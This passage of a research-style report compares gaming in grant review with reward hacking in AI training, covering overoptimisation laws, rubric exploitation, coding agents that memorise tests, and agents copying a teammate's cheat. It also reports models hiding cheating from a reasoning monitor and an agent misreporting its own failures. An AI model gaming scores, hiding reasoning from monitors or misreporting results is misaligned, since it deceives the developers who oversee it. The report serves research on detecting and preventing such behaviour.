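Rewriting did not reliably raise scores. Asking for all six stronger versions at once raised them substantially when Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, but hardly at all with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Further rounds added less and less, and feedback from an AI reviewer didn't consistently help. Low scores tended to rise and high scores to fall, though some of that would happen on any second reading, because extreme scores often contain large errors.

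Telling the AI reviewers to be strict lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did not make them consistently less sensitive to wording. Li and colleagues let the rewriters change tables, captions and the presentation of results, and their automatic checks covered only structural items such as citations and code, so some changes of substance may have gone undetected. The study cost about $29,000 in model fees, so a large funder could easily afford a smaller version to test its own AI reviewer.

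A model may also be a poor judge of its own work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do, such as planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it uses for employees. Hong (2026) tested six models this way in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

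A related problem is *self-preference*, in which a model grading work favours its own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could increase it. If the same holds for grant proposals, applicants who write with the funder's reviewing model will have an advantage, which the funder could reduce by using models from several companies. Researchers have also shown that some AI reviewers can be deceived into giving acceptable scores to unsound work.

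### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

The choice of reviewers also changes what people submit, which in turn affects how reviewers work. The model that Liu and colleagues used to study audits describes both effects. In it, *x* is the share of authors whose work is designed for acceptance rather than exploratory, and *y* is the share of reviews that are superficial rather than careful. The two payoff equations are

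D_A = α + βy

D_R = γ + κx

D_A is how much more an author gains from work designed for acceptance than from exploratory work. It equals α when every review is careful and rises by β as superficial reviewing spreads. D_R is how much more a reviewer gains from a superficial review than from a careful one. It equals γ when all authors do exploratory work and rises by κ as more of them write for acceptance, because reviewers then have more to review. Authors and reviewers gradually switch to whichever choice gains them more.

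Liu and colleagues illustrate the game with numbers they chose, not estimates from any real conference. An accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. Exploratory work subtracts 0.2 from the author's payoff, and work designed for acceptance subtracts 0.1. Careful reviewers accept 65 per cent of exploratory papers and 45 per cent of papers designed for acceptance, and superficial reviewers do the reverse. Under careful review, the expected payoff is therefore 0.45 for exploratory work and 0.35 for work designed for acceptance, so α is −0.1. Under superficial review, the payoffs are 0.25 and 0.55. The difference rises from −0.1 to 0.3, so β is 0.4. For reviewers, γ is −0.2 and κ is 0.4.

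With these numbers, authors prefer to write for acceptance once more than 25 per cent of reviews are superficial. Reviewers prefer to be superficial once more than half of authors write for acceptance. The game has two stable outcomes. Either all authors do exploratory work and all reviews are careful, or all authors write for acceptance and all reviews are superficial. Reviewers accept 65 per cent of papers in both cases, so the number of publications is the same. But if a paper written for acceptance is worth 60 per cent as much to science as an exploratory one, the second outcome produces 40 per cent less scientific value.

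Where a field ends up depends on where it starts. If authors and reviewers adapt at the same speed, the boundary between the two outcomes in this illustration lies along the downward-sloping curve

y(1 − y)³ = (27/16) x²(1 − x)²

that passes through *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 0.25. If 20 per cent of authors write for acceptance, careful reviewing takes over as long as fewer than about 58 per cent of reviews are superficial. If 80 per cent do, the limit is only about 5 per cent.

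This is why partial reform can fail. Suppose 80 per cent of authors write for acceptance and 80 per cent of reviews are superficial. A campaign then cuts superficial reviews to 20 per cent. Authors now gain 0.02 more from exploratory work than from writing for acceptance, so they start to switch. But reviewers still have many papers written for acceptance to read, and they gain 0.12 more from a superficial review than from a careful one. They return to superficial reviews before enough authors have switched, and the authors soon switch back too.

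A larger reform can succeed. In the illustration, a permanent reward of more than 0.2 for each careful review makes careful reviewing worthwhile from any starting point where both kinds of author and reviewer exist. A temporary reward of 0.3 also works from the 80 per cent starting point if it lasts for about 43 units of the model's time, which do not correspond to weeks or years. As with temporary audits, the effect continues after the reward ends.

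Even when every review is careful, authors can gain more by writing for acceptance if it takes less work. If they can submit twice as many papers this way, they gain 2 × 0.35, or 0.70, compared with 0.45 for exploratory work. Most competitions also have limited places. When Liu and colleagues capped acceptances in the model at 30 per cent, a field that started with mostly careful reviews kept them, but about a quarter of its authors still wrote for acceptance. The model's thresholds can't be carried over to a real competition, so a funder should find out how its own applicants and reviewers respond to each other before it pays for a reform.

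### Planting flaws

A review body can test its reviewers by giving them submissions with known flaws. The best-known trials took place at the medical journal *BMJ*. *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (Godlee, Gale and Martyn, 1998) describes one in which the researchers inserted eight weaknesses into a paper the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a review commented on an average of two weaknesses, and hiding the authors' names did not help them find more.

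In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of them between papers had only a small effect.

These trials show that reviewers miss most serious errors even when nobody has tried to hide them. They don't show how often real authors make such errors, or whether gaming makes them harder to find. To test for gaming, a funder could write a plain and a polished version of the same flawed proposal and randomly assign each reviewer one version. If fewer reviewers notice the flaw in the polished version, polish is distracting them from the substance. If reviewers score the polished version higher but notice the flaw just as often,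 the funder may only need to change how reviewers turn their findings into scores.

University Affairs' *Could fake grants help clean up the peer review process?* proposes planting fake applications in real competitions, with senior researchers as volunteer applicants. In the comments, the writer suggests that one in 200 would be enough. A competition with 1,000 proposals would then have five fakes, or 15 readings if three reviewers read each one. If reviewers catch about 30 per cent of the flaws, an estimate of that rate from 15 readings could easily be off by 23 percentage points either way, so the funder would have to combine results from many years. To detect a fall in the catch rate from 30 per cent for the plain versions to 20 per cent for the polished ones, it would need roughly 290 readings of each.

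Several commenters also object that fake applications are unethical and waste reviewers' time. A funder could partly meet this objection by asking reviewers for consent in advance and paying them for the extra work, although reviewers who expect a fake may read more carefully than usual. Testing AI reviewers this way costs little and wastes nobody's time, so a funder that uses them has little excuse for skipping the test.

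### A second panel with hidden criteria

A funder can also send a random sample of proposals to a second panel, which judges them by criteria that applicants never see. This panel might have more time or access to raw data. If the main panel's scores rise over several years while the second panel's stay flat, applicants are probably learning to satisfy the published criteria without improving their projects.

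Disagreement between the two panels in a single year is much weaker evidence of gaming. In the NeurIPS experiments, two committees with the same criteria disagreed about roughly half of the accepted papers, and panels with different criteria will naturally disagree more. The funder therefore needs a comparison, such as how much the same two panels disagree before and after it publishes its criteria. It could also check whether the gap between the two panels' scores is larger for applicants who have a grants office.

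Two panels can also agree because both like the same fluent prose, so a second panel works best when it relies on different evidence as well as different criteria. The funder should keep the second panel's scores out of award decisions, because once they affect who gets money, applicants have a reason to find out what that panel wants.

### Following up the near-misses

Funders usually know what happened to the projects they paid for but very little about the ones they rejected. A funder can follow applicants who narrowly missed a grant to check whether it turned away work as good as what it funded.

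A funder can easily misread a comparison of applicants just above and just below the funding line. If both groups later do equally well, the scores may still be good, because even a perfect panel would put projects of almost equal quality on either side of the line. If the winners do better, the grant itself may be the reason. Comparing rejected applicants across a wider range of scores is more informative. Those with higher scores should generally go on to do better work, and if they don't, the scores in that range contain little information. The funder still wouldn't know whether gaming or ordinary error was to blame.

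A funder can learn more by comparing applicants who reached the same total score in different ways. Suppose 100 applicants who narrowly missed funding earned their marks mainly from their work plans, and another 100 mainly from their pilot results. Five years later, 30 of the first group and 45 of the second have produced findings that others can reproduce. The funder has probably been giving work plans too much weight. If the two groups did equally well in earlier years, work plans have become a worse guide, which is what gaming would cause.

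Official marks may not show what decided a case. Kolarz and Machado (2025), in *Inside the Funding Process*, used generative AI to analyse reviewers' reports from the Austrian Science Fund's Emerging Fields programme and work out which criteria mattered most to the reviewers. A funder could group its near-misses in the same way, but it would also need to measure outcomes that are harder to game than a list of papers.

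### Rising scores and falling variety

Funders can get the quickest warning of gaming from data they already have. If average scores rise while proposals become more alike, applicants may be converging on whatever reviewers reward. Qian and colleagues found that proposals with heavier AI use tended to be closer to recently funded work, so a fall in variety is a realistic sign to look for.

Reviewers' standards may drift too, so the funder should mix a few old proposals into each year's pile and have reviewers mark them without knowing their age. If the old proposals also get higher marks than before, reviewers have become more generous. This works only for proposals that don't reveal their date. Panels that must give a fixed share of top marks can't show a rise at all, so the funder can detect a change there only by comparing new proposals with the old ones.

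Variety is harder to interpret. Shared writing tools can make proposals sound alike even when their ideas differ, so the funder should ask experts to compare the questions and methods in a sample of them. The ideas themselves can also become more alike for honest reasons, such as when a breakthrough draws many good scientists to the same topic. And if there are several ways to please the panel, applicants can game the review without their proposals becoming more alike.

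## Evaluators for AI systems that are trained to score well

AI developers who train a model to score well face the same problem as funders, on a much larger scale. A funder sees an applicant's work once or twice a year, while a developer may score millions of answers from one model and use every score to change it. But the developer also owns the model and can inspect it, stop it or restore an earlier version.

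### How a score becomes the target

Training starts from a model that already writes reasonable answers. The model writes several answers to each question, an evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to favour the kinds that score better. This cycle, called *reinforcement learning*, repeats hundreds or thousands of times. The model doesn't need any information about how the evaluator works. If answers that thank the user score slightly higher, the model will thank users more and more often, whether or not they like being thanked.

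The evaluator is often a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train the reward model to give each answer a number *r* that predicts their choices. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

so an answer that scores one point higher should win 73 per cent of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, stresses that the answers to be scored come from the current version of the model. The reward model therefore has to judge answers that look less and less like the ones people compared.

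For questions in fields such as medicine, developers may write a rubric instead. A second model, the *judge*, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. Suppose a rubric gives 3 marks for naming a dangerous drug interaction, 1 for listing side effects and 1 for advising the reader to see a doctor. A model that ends every answer with "see your doctor" earns a fifth of the marks even if the rest of the answer is wrong. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary and is judged well organised each time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that flattery, self-praise and padding also raise the scores some judges give.

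Programmers can use automatic tests, which run the model's code and check the output. Persuasive writing can't change a test's result, but tests cover only the cases their writer thought of. A program that only stores the right output for each test passes them all, even though it can't handle any other input.

Developers can also use these evaluators without changing the model, by generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This is called *best-of-n* selection, and it is similar to writing many drafts of an application and submitting the one a mock panel liked best.

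### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how quality changes as the score rises. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a *gold* reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in place of human raters. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised against a proxy and measured the quality of the results with the gold model.

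They tracked how far the optimised model had moved from its starting point with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability that the new model gives answer *x*, and Q(x) is the probability that the starting model does. The divergence, measured in *nats*, is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as the new model more often gives answers that the starting model rarely gave. For best-of-n selection it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so it is about 6 nats when choosing the best of 1,000 answers and about 10 when choosing the best of 60,000.

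If *d* is the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how much quality the first steps of optimisation add, and β describes how quickly the gains turn into losses. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, for example, the peak comes when a developer picks the best of about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The proxy score keeps rising after the peak, so a developer who watches only that score won't see quality fall.

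The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. Larger proxies and more data gave better results. A larger model under training reached its peak at almost the same distance as a smaller one. The experiments used GPT-3-family models, which are now very old, so the coefficients matter less than the shape of the curves.

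### How much data and accuracy help

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with newer models and asked how far developers can safely optimise with a given amount of data. In their theory, the gain in quality is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Developers should therefore let *K* grow only about as fast as the logarithm of *M*. If they stop sooner, they miss improvements that the data could support, and if they go further, they risk optimising the reward model's mistakes.

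The gain grows slowly because of the logarithm. When data are the limit, and ignoring *p*, doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gain and log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the test barely distinguishes between them. The test does rule out growth in proportion to *M*, which explained only 57 per cent. They selected among answers from a fixed model rather than training a new one, and they again used a model in place of people.

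A more accurate evaluator can be worse to train against. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models to write stories, with other models judging which of two stories was better. Some judges reasoned in writing before deciding and others answered at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the judges that answered at once produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons.

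In one run, a writer was trained against a reasoning judge whose accuracy had been raised from 60 to 83 per cent by special preparation. The writer's Elo rating (the kind used in chess) from a larger gold judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual scale, a gap that size means winning about 85 per cent of comparisons. At the point in training where the first writer had fallen to 501, a writer trained against the same kind of judge without the preparation was slightly better, at 542.

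Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold judge also answered without reasoning first, so it may have shared some preferences with the judges that did the same. A follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive. Still, a developer choosing between evaluators would be wise to train a small model against each and compare the results, instead of relying on accuracy scores.

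### How models exploit rubrics and tests

A rubric can fail because the judge applies it badly or because it asks for the wrong things. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two failures by training the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, against a weak judge and a strong one. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The table shows the share of those marks that all three rejected.

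| Judge used in training | Agreement with the panel before training | Rejected marks, medicine | Rejected marks, science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 83% medicine, 76% science | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge looked fairly reliable before training, but the panel considered two-thirds of the new medical marks it gave by the end to be wrong. Training had steered the model towards the judge's mistakes. The most common mistakes were accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, assuming something the answer never stated, and accepting a related point instead of the required one. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

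The other problem remained even when the rubric was applied correctly. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 per cent when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual accuracy and 2.9 for conciseness.

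Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and only 9 per cent was for avoiding errors or other faults. It is easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. The evidence is a correlation, and a proper test would be to train a model against rubrics that put more weight on faults.

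The researchers also found a warning signal that takes little compute. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write those answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this likelihood stopped improving within 100 steps of the point where quality peaked, while the judge's score rose until about the end. Each run used only one random starting point, so the signal needs more testing before developers rely on it.

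The strongest coding agents also do much better on tests they can see than on hidden ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked features separately, and the hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group results, while a hidden test might do both at once.

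Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates was below about 21 percentage points on tasks with under 10,000 lines of code, but reached 100 points on some with over 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only a fifth of the variation. Letting agents search for longer did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

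Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as *reward hacking*, the usual name for gaming by AI systems, but part of it is probably ordinary failure. An agent may build parts that work and then fail to connect them. One agent, though, was almost certainly gaming, because it wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

### Penalties for moving away from the starting model

The commonest defence is to subtract a penalty for distance. If *U* is the score, the developer trains the model to maximise

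average U − β × KL

where β now sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that the reward model is fairly reliable near the starting model, so the new model should leave that region only for a large gain in score. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, the penalty worked about as well as stopping earlier, and did not improve the quality available at a given distance. They warn that this may depend on the training settings.

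The penalty can fail completely if very large errors are not rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call errors *heavy-tailed* when the chance of an error above *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while barely differing from the starting model.

For example, suppose the chance that the reward model overrates one of the starting model's answers by more than *t* is 1/t². An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a million answers. If training makes such answers appear once in a hundred, the average score rises by about 20, and the distance from the starting model is only 0.08 nats. With bigger errors, the same rise takes even less distance. Errors above a million start out at one in a trillion answers, and if training raises them to one in 100,000, the average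 score again rises by about 20, but the distance is only 0.00015 nats. Nearly all the answers are then the same as before training, so average quality barely changes despite the higher score.

If errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 20 would take at least 200 nats, and the penalty would prevent it. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty can raise quality as far as the developer wants if errors and quality are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, and quality has no upper limit.

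They then checked two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked close to a bell curve. They also searched for text that one of the models overrated. Giving the best example they found as 1 per cent of answers would have required over 13 nats and raised the average score by only a few hundredths of a point. This suggests that heavy tails were not a problem for those models. But both were small, and a reward based on money earned or users gained could easily have heavier tails.

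A score with an upper limit rules out this particular failure, but Mahmoud and colleagues' models still learned to exploit rubric scores that ran from 0 to 1. So a developer also needs to know when to stop optimizing for the score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term *hacking threshold* for the point where further selection starts to lower true quality, and proposes ways to hedge between the score and the starting model. Finding that threshold requires an independent measure of quality, such as careful human ratings of a few hundred answers.

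### Ensembles and cautious scores

A developer can train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose four reward models score one answer 9, 9, 9 and 3, and all score another answer 7. The first answer has the higher average, 7.5 against 7, but a developer who compares the lowest scores picks the second. This method protects against mistakes that only some of the models make.

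*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to best-of-n selection by subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer about which the evaluator is uncertain. The uncertainty should be low for typical answers and high for unusual ones, which are more likely to exploit the evaluator. The penalty also lowers the scores of unusual answers that are excellent.

Aouad and colleagues review research finding that ensembles and cautious scoring reduce overoptimisation, though ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" it, in the words of one paper's title. The weakness of an ensemble is that its members can share mistakes. If all four reward models learned from raters who liked confident answers, they will all overrate confidence, and their scores will agree despite the error. The 20 readers in the proposed conference review had the same weakness.

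### Retraining the evaluator and adding automatic checks

When a model learns to fool its evaluator, the developer can collect the answers that fooled it, have people rate them, and retrain the evaluator on the corrected ratings. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeating this process slows overoptimisation, but that each round brings a smaller gain.

One reason may be that a model in training can find new weaknesses in the evaluator faster than people can correct them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research organisation FAR.AI, warns of this and adds that the model may learn to fool the people as well. Retraining can also make the evaluator worse at ordinary work, as Ehrenberg and colleagues found with image classifiers. FAR.AI calls this loss of accuracy a *robustness tax* and cites a defended classifier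 from 2022 that was only as accurate on ordinary images as undefended ones from 2018.

Making the rubric harder to exploit takes fewer resources. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random fraction of the criteria at each training step, which should make it harder for a model to rely on a fixed template. But a random draw leaves the model's average incentives much the same, as it did for a funder's applicants. Any benefit probably comes from random scoring disrupting learning, so it may shrink with longer training.

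Automatic checks can also replace some of the judge's decisions. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses fixed rules wherever they can decide a criterion. For each remaining criterion, it shows the judge only the material needed to decide it. This leaves fewer judgements for a model to exploit. A rule can reliably catch repeated text or an answer in the wrong language, but not a misleading argument. For code, *SpecBench* suggests that developers should include hidden tests that combine several features, because a collection of separate fixes fails such tests.

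### Quantilisation

Another approach is to optimise less. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantiliser*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser takes a distribution of actions that people trust, such as those a human might take, ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random, weighted by its original probability. When *q* is 1 it imitates people, and as *q* approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action.

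The quantiliser puts all the probability on the top fraction *q*, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times as large, as long as no action has negative harm that could offset the rest. Suppose one answer in 10,000 from a trusted model does 1,000 units of harm and the rest do none, an average of 0.1 per answer. A quantiliser with *q* at 0.1 has an expected harm of at most 1. A system that always picks the highest score might choose the harmful answer every time, for an average of 1,000.

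This limit is stricter than a KL penalty. In the heavy-tailed example above, the model moved only 0.08 nats while making one group of answers 10,000 times as likely. A quantiliser with *q* at 0.1 could have made them at most ten times as likely. Best-of-10 selection has the same limit but raises scores less. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten answers averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, while a random answer from the top tenth averages 1.75. Taylor proved that quantilising is the best strategy under a limit of this kind.

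*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the quantiliser's guarantee depends on actions not being much better than their scores, though they can be much worse. If actions can also be arbitrarily better, only pure imitation has a guarantee, because large hidden benefits in the trusted distribution could offset equally large hidden harms, and the quantiliser might keep only the harms.

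Carey also tested quantilisers on three simple control tasks with deliberately misleading scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, although the aim was to move forward without falling. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gamed the score in all three tasks. The quantilisers avoided this and did better, but a quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task. In the other two, quantilisers did slightly worse than imitation.

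*Embedded Agency* adds that it isn't clear where a trusted distribution would come from, and that lowering *q* may seem to improve performance steadily until the quantiliser suddenly fails. A quantiliser that designs its own successors also has no particular reason to make them quantilisers.

### Why a changing pool breaks the bound

A partial lottery is a quantiliser whose distribution is the pool of applications. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are fraudulent. A funder that draws 200 winners at random from the best 400 uses a *q* of 0.4, so frauds make up at most 2.5 per cent of winners on average, even if all of them reach the draw. If the funder instead funds the best 200, the limit is 5 per cent. A single prize for the best proposal has no useful limit, because a fraud could win it every time.

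Now suppose 300 more people see that the draw is easy to enter and send convincing frauds. If all 310 frauds rank among the best 400, they win about 155 of the 200 grants. The limit still holds for the new pool, but the funder based its promise of 2.5 per cent on the old one. A commenter on *when to use quantilization* makes the same point about choosing teachers at random from those above a performance threshold: if every teacher exploits the measure as far as possible, nothing limits how much of the measured performance is fake.

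A developer can avoid this by always sampling from a stored copy of the starting model, which doesn't change as it produces answers. But the advantage disappears if the developer trains a new model on the selected answers and then quantilises that one. With *q* at 0.1, the bound allows a harmful answer that the first model gave once in 10,000 times to appear once in 1,000 times after one round, once in 10 after three, and every time after four.

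### Human submitters and trained systems

| | Human submitters | AI systems in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of attempts | A few submissions a year, plus private drafts | Thousands or millions of scored answers |
| Knowledge of the evaluator | Published criteria, past decisions and contacts | A score for every answer, and sometimes the tests themselves |
| Cost of gaming | Time, money and risk | Almost nothing extra, unless the developer adds a penalty |
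| Other motives | Curiosity, pride in good work, loyalty to a field | Whatever habits earlier training left, which vary by model and setting |
| Legal and reputational penalties | Bans, repayment, a damaged career | No direct equivalent, though a developer can lower the score or withdraw the model |
| Can the evaluator inspect or reshape the submitter? | It can interview people and ask for records, but has little power to change them | The developer can read logs, study the model's internal activity, retrain it or restore an old version |

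A well-behaved model may not stay that way, although the row on motives might suggest it will. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 20,111 AI agents in 17 experiments. Each programming problem included a faulty test that only code written to fool it could pass, and the agents' instructions forbade such code. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. The figure was 94 per cent among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had passed, and 4 per cent among those who saw only honest work.

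Rejecting the cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them in the team's records still cheated, because the records showed them a method that worked on the test. A warning from an honest agent was more effective, and in one experiment it cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. Responses also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. None of these agents was learning from a score during the experiment, so the results show how models respond to their surroundings, not how training changes them.

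### Which remedies carry over

Frankel and Kartik's advice to put less weight on the score assumes that gaming has a downside for whoever does it, but a model in training faces none unless the developer adds a penalty. If the developer maximises the score minus a penalty for how far the model has moved, halving the weight on the score has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Without a penalty, halving every score may have no effect, because some common algorithms rescale the scores within each group of answers. Raychev and colleagues found that a bonus they had added when training their judges cancelled out in this way.

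Limits on attempts work better for AI systems than for people, because there are no private drafts. The developer knows how many answers it has scored and can stop when an independent measure of quality begins to fall. Secret criteria also work better, since a model can't ask former panel members what they are. But the criteria can still leak through the developer's decisions. FAR.AI points out that if a developer uses a check to decide which training runs to stop or which settings to change, the surviving models will tend to be ones that happen to pass it.

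The earlier advice to keep a second panel's scores out of award decisions applies here as well. Vaid describes an earlier study in which developers used a monitor to read a model's written reasoning and catch cheating. When they added the monitor to the training reward, models under strong optimisation kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it. Work records remain useful evidence, but a developer who trains against them may no longer be able to rely on them to catch cheating.

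Remedies that rely on what people stand to lose transfer least well to AI systems. A ban or a large fine deters an applicant who knows about it and plans ahead. In training, a penalty only makes the system less likely to give the answers that the evaluator catches, and the ones it misses can become more common. Appeals depend on submitters knowing how good their work is and having to pay to try again, and a developer would have to build both conditions into an AI system. Some alignment researchers would rather not build systems that aim at high evaluations.

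Tests with planted flaws are easy to apply to AI systems and cost much less there. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* plants known biases in a judge and tracks how a model learns to exploit them during training. Developers can also train two copies of the same model against different evaluators and see which copy turns out better, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, whereas a funder would need two identical sets of applicants.

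## Whether an evaluator can, or needs to, be robust

The remedies described so far make an evaluator harder to fool, or make fooling it less worthwhile. Turner and Baker (2022) argue in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* that no evaluator will withstand a very capable system that aims to score well, so developers of advanced AI should instead build systems that care about the work itself. Critics reply that this may be just as hard. Researchers also disagree about whether judging work is easier than producing it, which matters because some of them want AI to do much of the alignment research while people judge the results.

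### An agent that aims at high grades

Turner and Baker imagine a developer who wants an AI system to make as many diamonds as possible. One part, the *actor*, proposes plans, and another, the *grader*, predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. The actor aims mainly or only for a high grade, which Turner calls *grader optimisation*. The argument against this design has three premises.

The first is that such an actor looks for whatever plan gets the highest grade. It cares about diamonds only as a way to get that grade.

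The second is that a wide enough search will find plans that fool the grader, and the best of these will get higher grades than any honest plan. Suppose a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, which makes 10²⁰ possible plans. If only one in a trillion fools the grader, 100 million of them do. An actor that considers three plans will almost certainly never come across one. The optimiser's curse is strongest when an actor searches the whole space, because it will then find the plan that fools the grader most.

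The third premise is that nobody will build a grader without such errors. In a follow-up essay, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Turner reports being about 95 per cent confident that developers won't train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident that they won't even if the grader is somewhat smarter. Both figures are personal judgements. Turner and Baker think even a group of people who spent 5,000 years evaluating each plan would fail as graders, because some plan would contain something that impaired their thinking and led them to give it a huge rating.

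If all three premises hold, a capable actor will end up with plans that fool the grader. Turner and Baker expect the same result for much simpler goals, such as planting flowers or moving a single strawberry. They conclude that the difficulty comes from the design, not from the complexity of what people want.

The argument has limits, some of which Turner points out. Nobody can fool a grader that gives full marks to one exact plan and zero to everything else, but the developer must already know the plan to build such a grader. The problem is also milder if the actor can only choose from a short list of actions. If grades have a maximum, some good plans may reach it, but Turner and Baker suspect that many bad plans would too. If a thousand good plans and a million bad ones tie for the top grade, an actor that picks among them at random will choose a good one about one time in a thousand.

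### The two children

Turner and Baker compare two ways a mother might change a child who misbehaves at school. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well. They call the results *value-child* and *evaluation-child*.

At first both children behave the same. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and she would unknowingly give slightly higher ratings to plans that involve being near the teacher. Evaluation-child works this out and spends a little less time studying and a little more near the teacher, while value-child keeps studying. If both become vastly more intelligent, evaluation-child may discover that writing strange symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at a certain angle would earn a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

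The mother doesn't need to see any of this, because evaluation-child works from a mental model of her. So a developer can't solve the problem by stopping the AI from tampering with the grader.

Someone can judge their own plans without being a grader optimiser. A person who thinks of five ways to spend the day with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is just planning. They would be a grader optimiser if their only goal in life were to find the plan they would rate as most fun.

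### Motivated by a grade or trained with one

Turner's argument is about what a finished system aims at, not whether developers used grades to train it. Grades change a system during training, and it may come to value the work, to value high grades, or to do something else that happened to score well.

Turner's own proposal for a diamond-making AI uses grades in this way. It starts with a model that has already learned about the world, then rewards the model when it collects diamonds.

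The failures described in the previous section therefore don't show that the models were aiming for high scores. A model that pads its answers may have learned to do so out of habit. Suppose one model pads to get high scores and another pads out of habit. If a developer tells both that the judge now ignores length, the first will stop padding, while the second may continue. The first would look better behaved in this test, although it is the kind of model Turner warns about.

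### Whether instilling values is any easier

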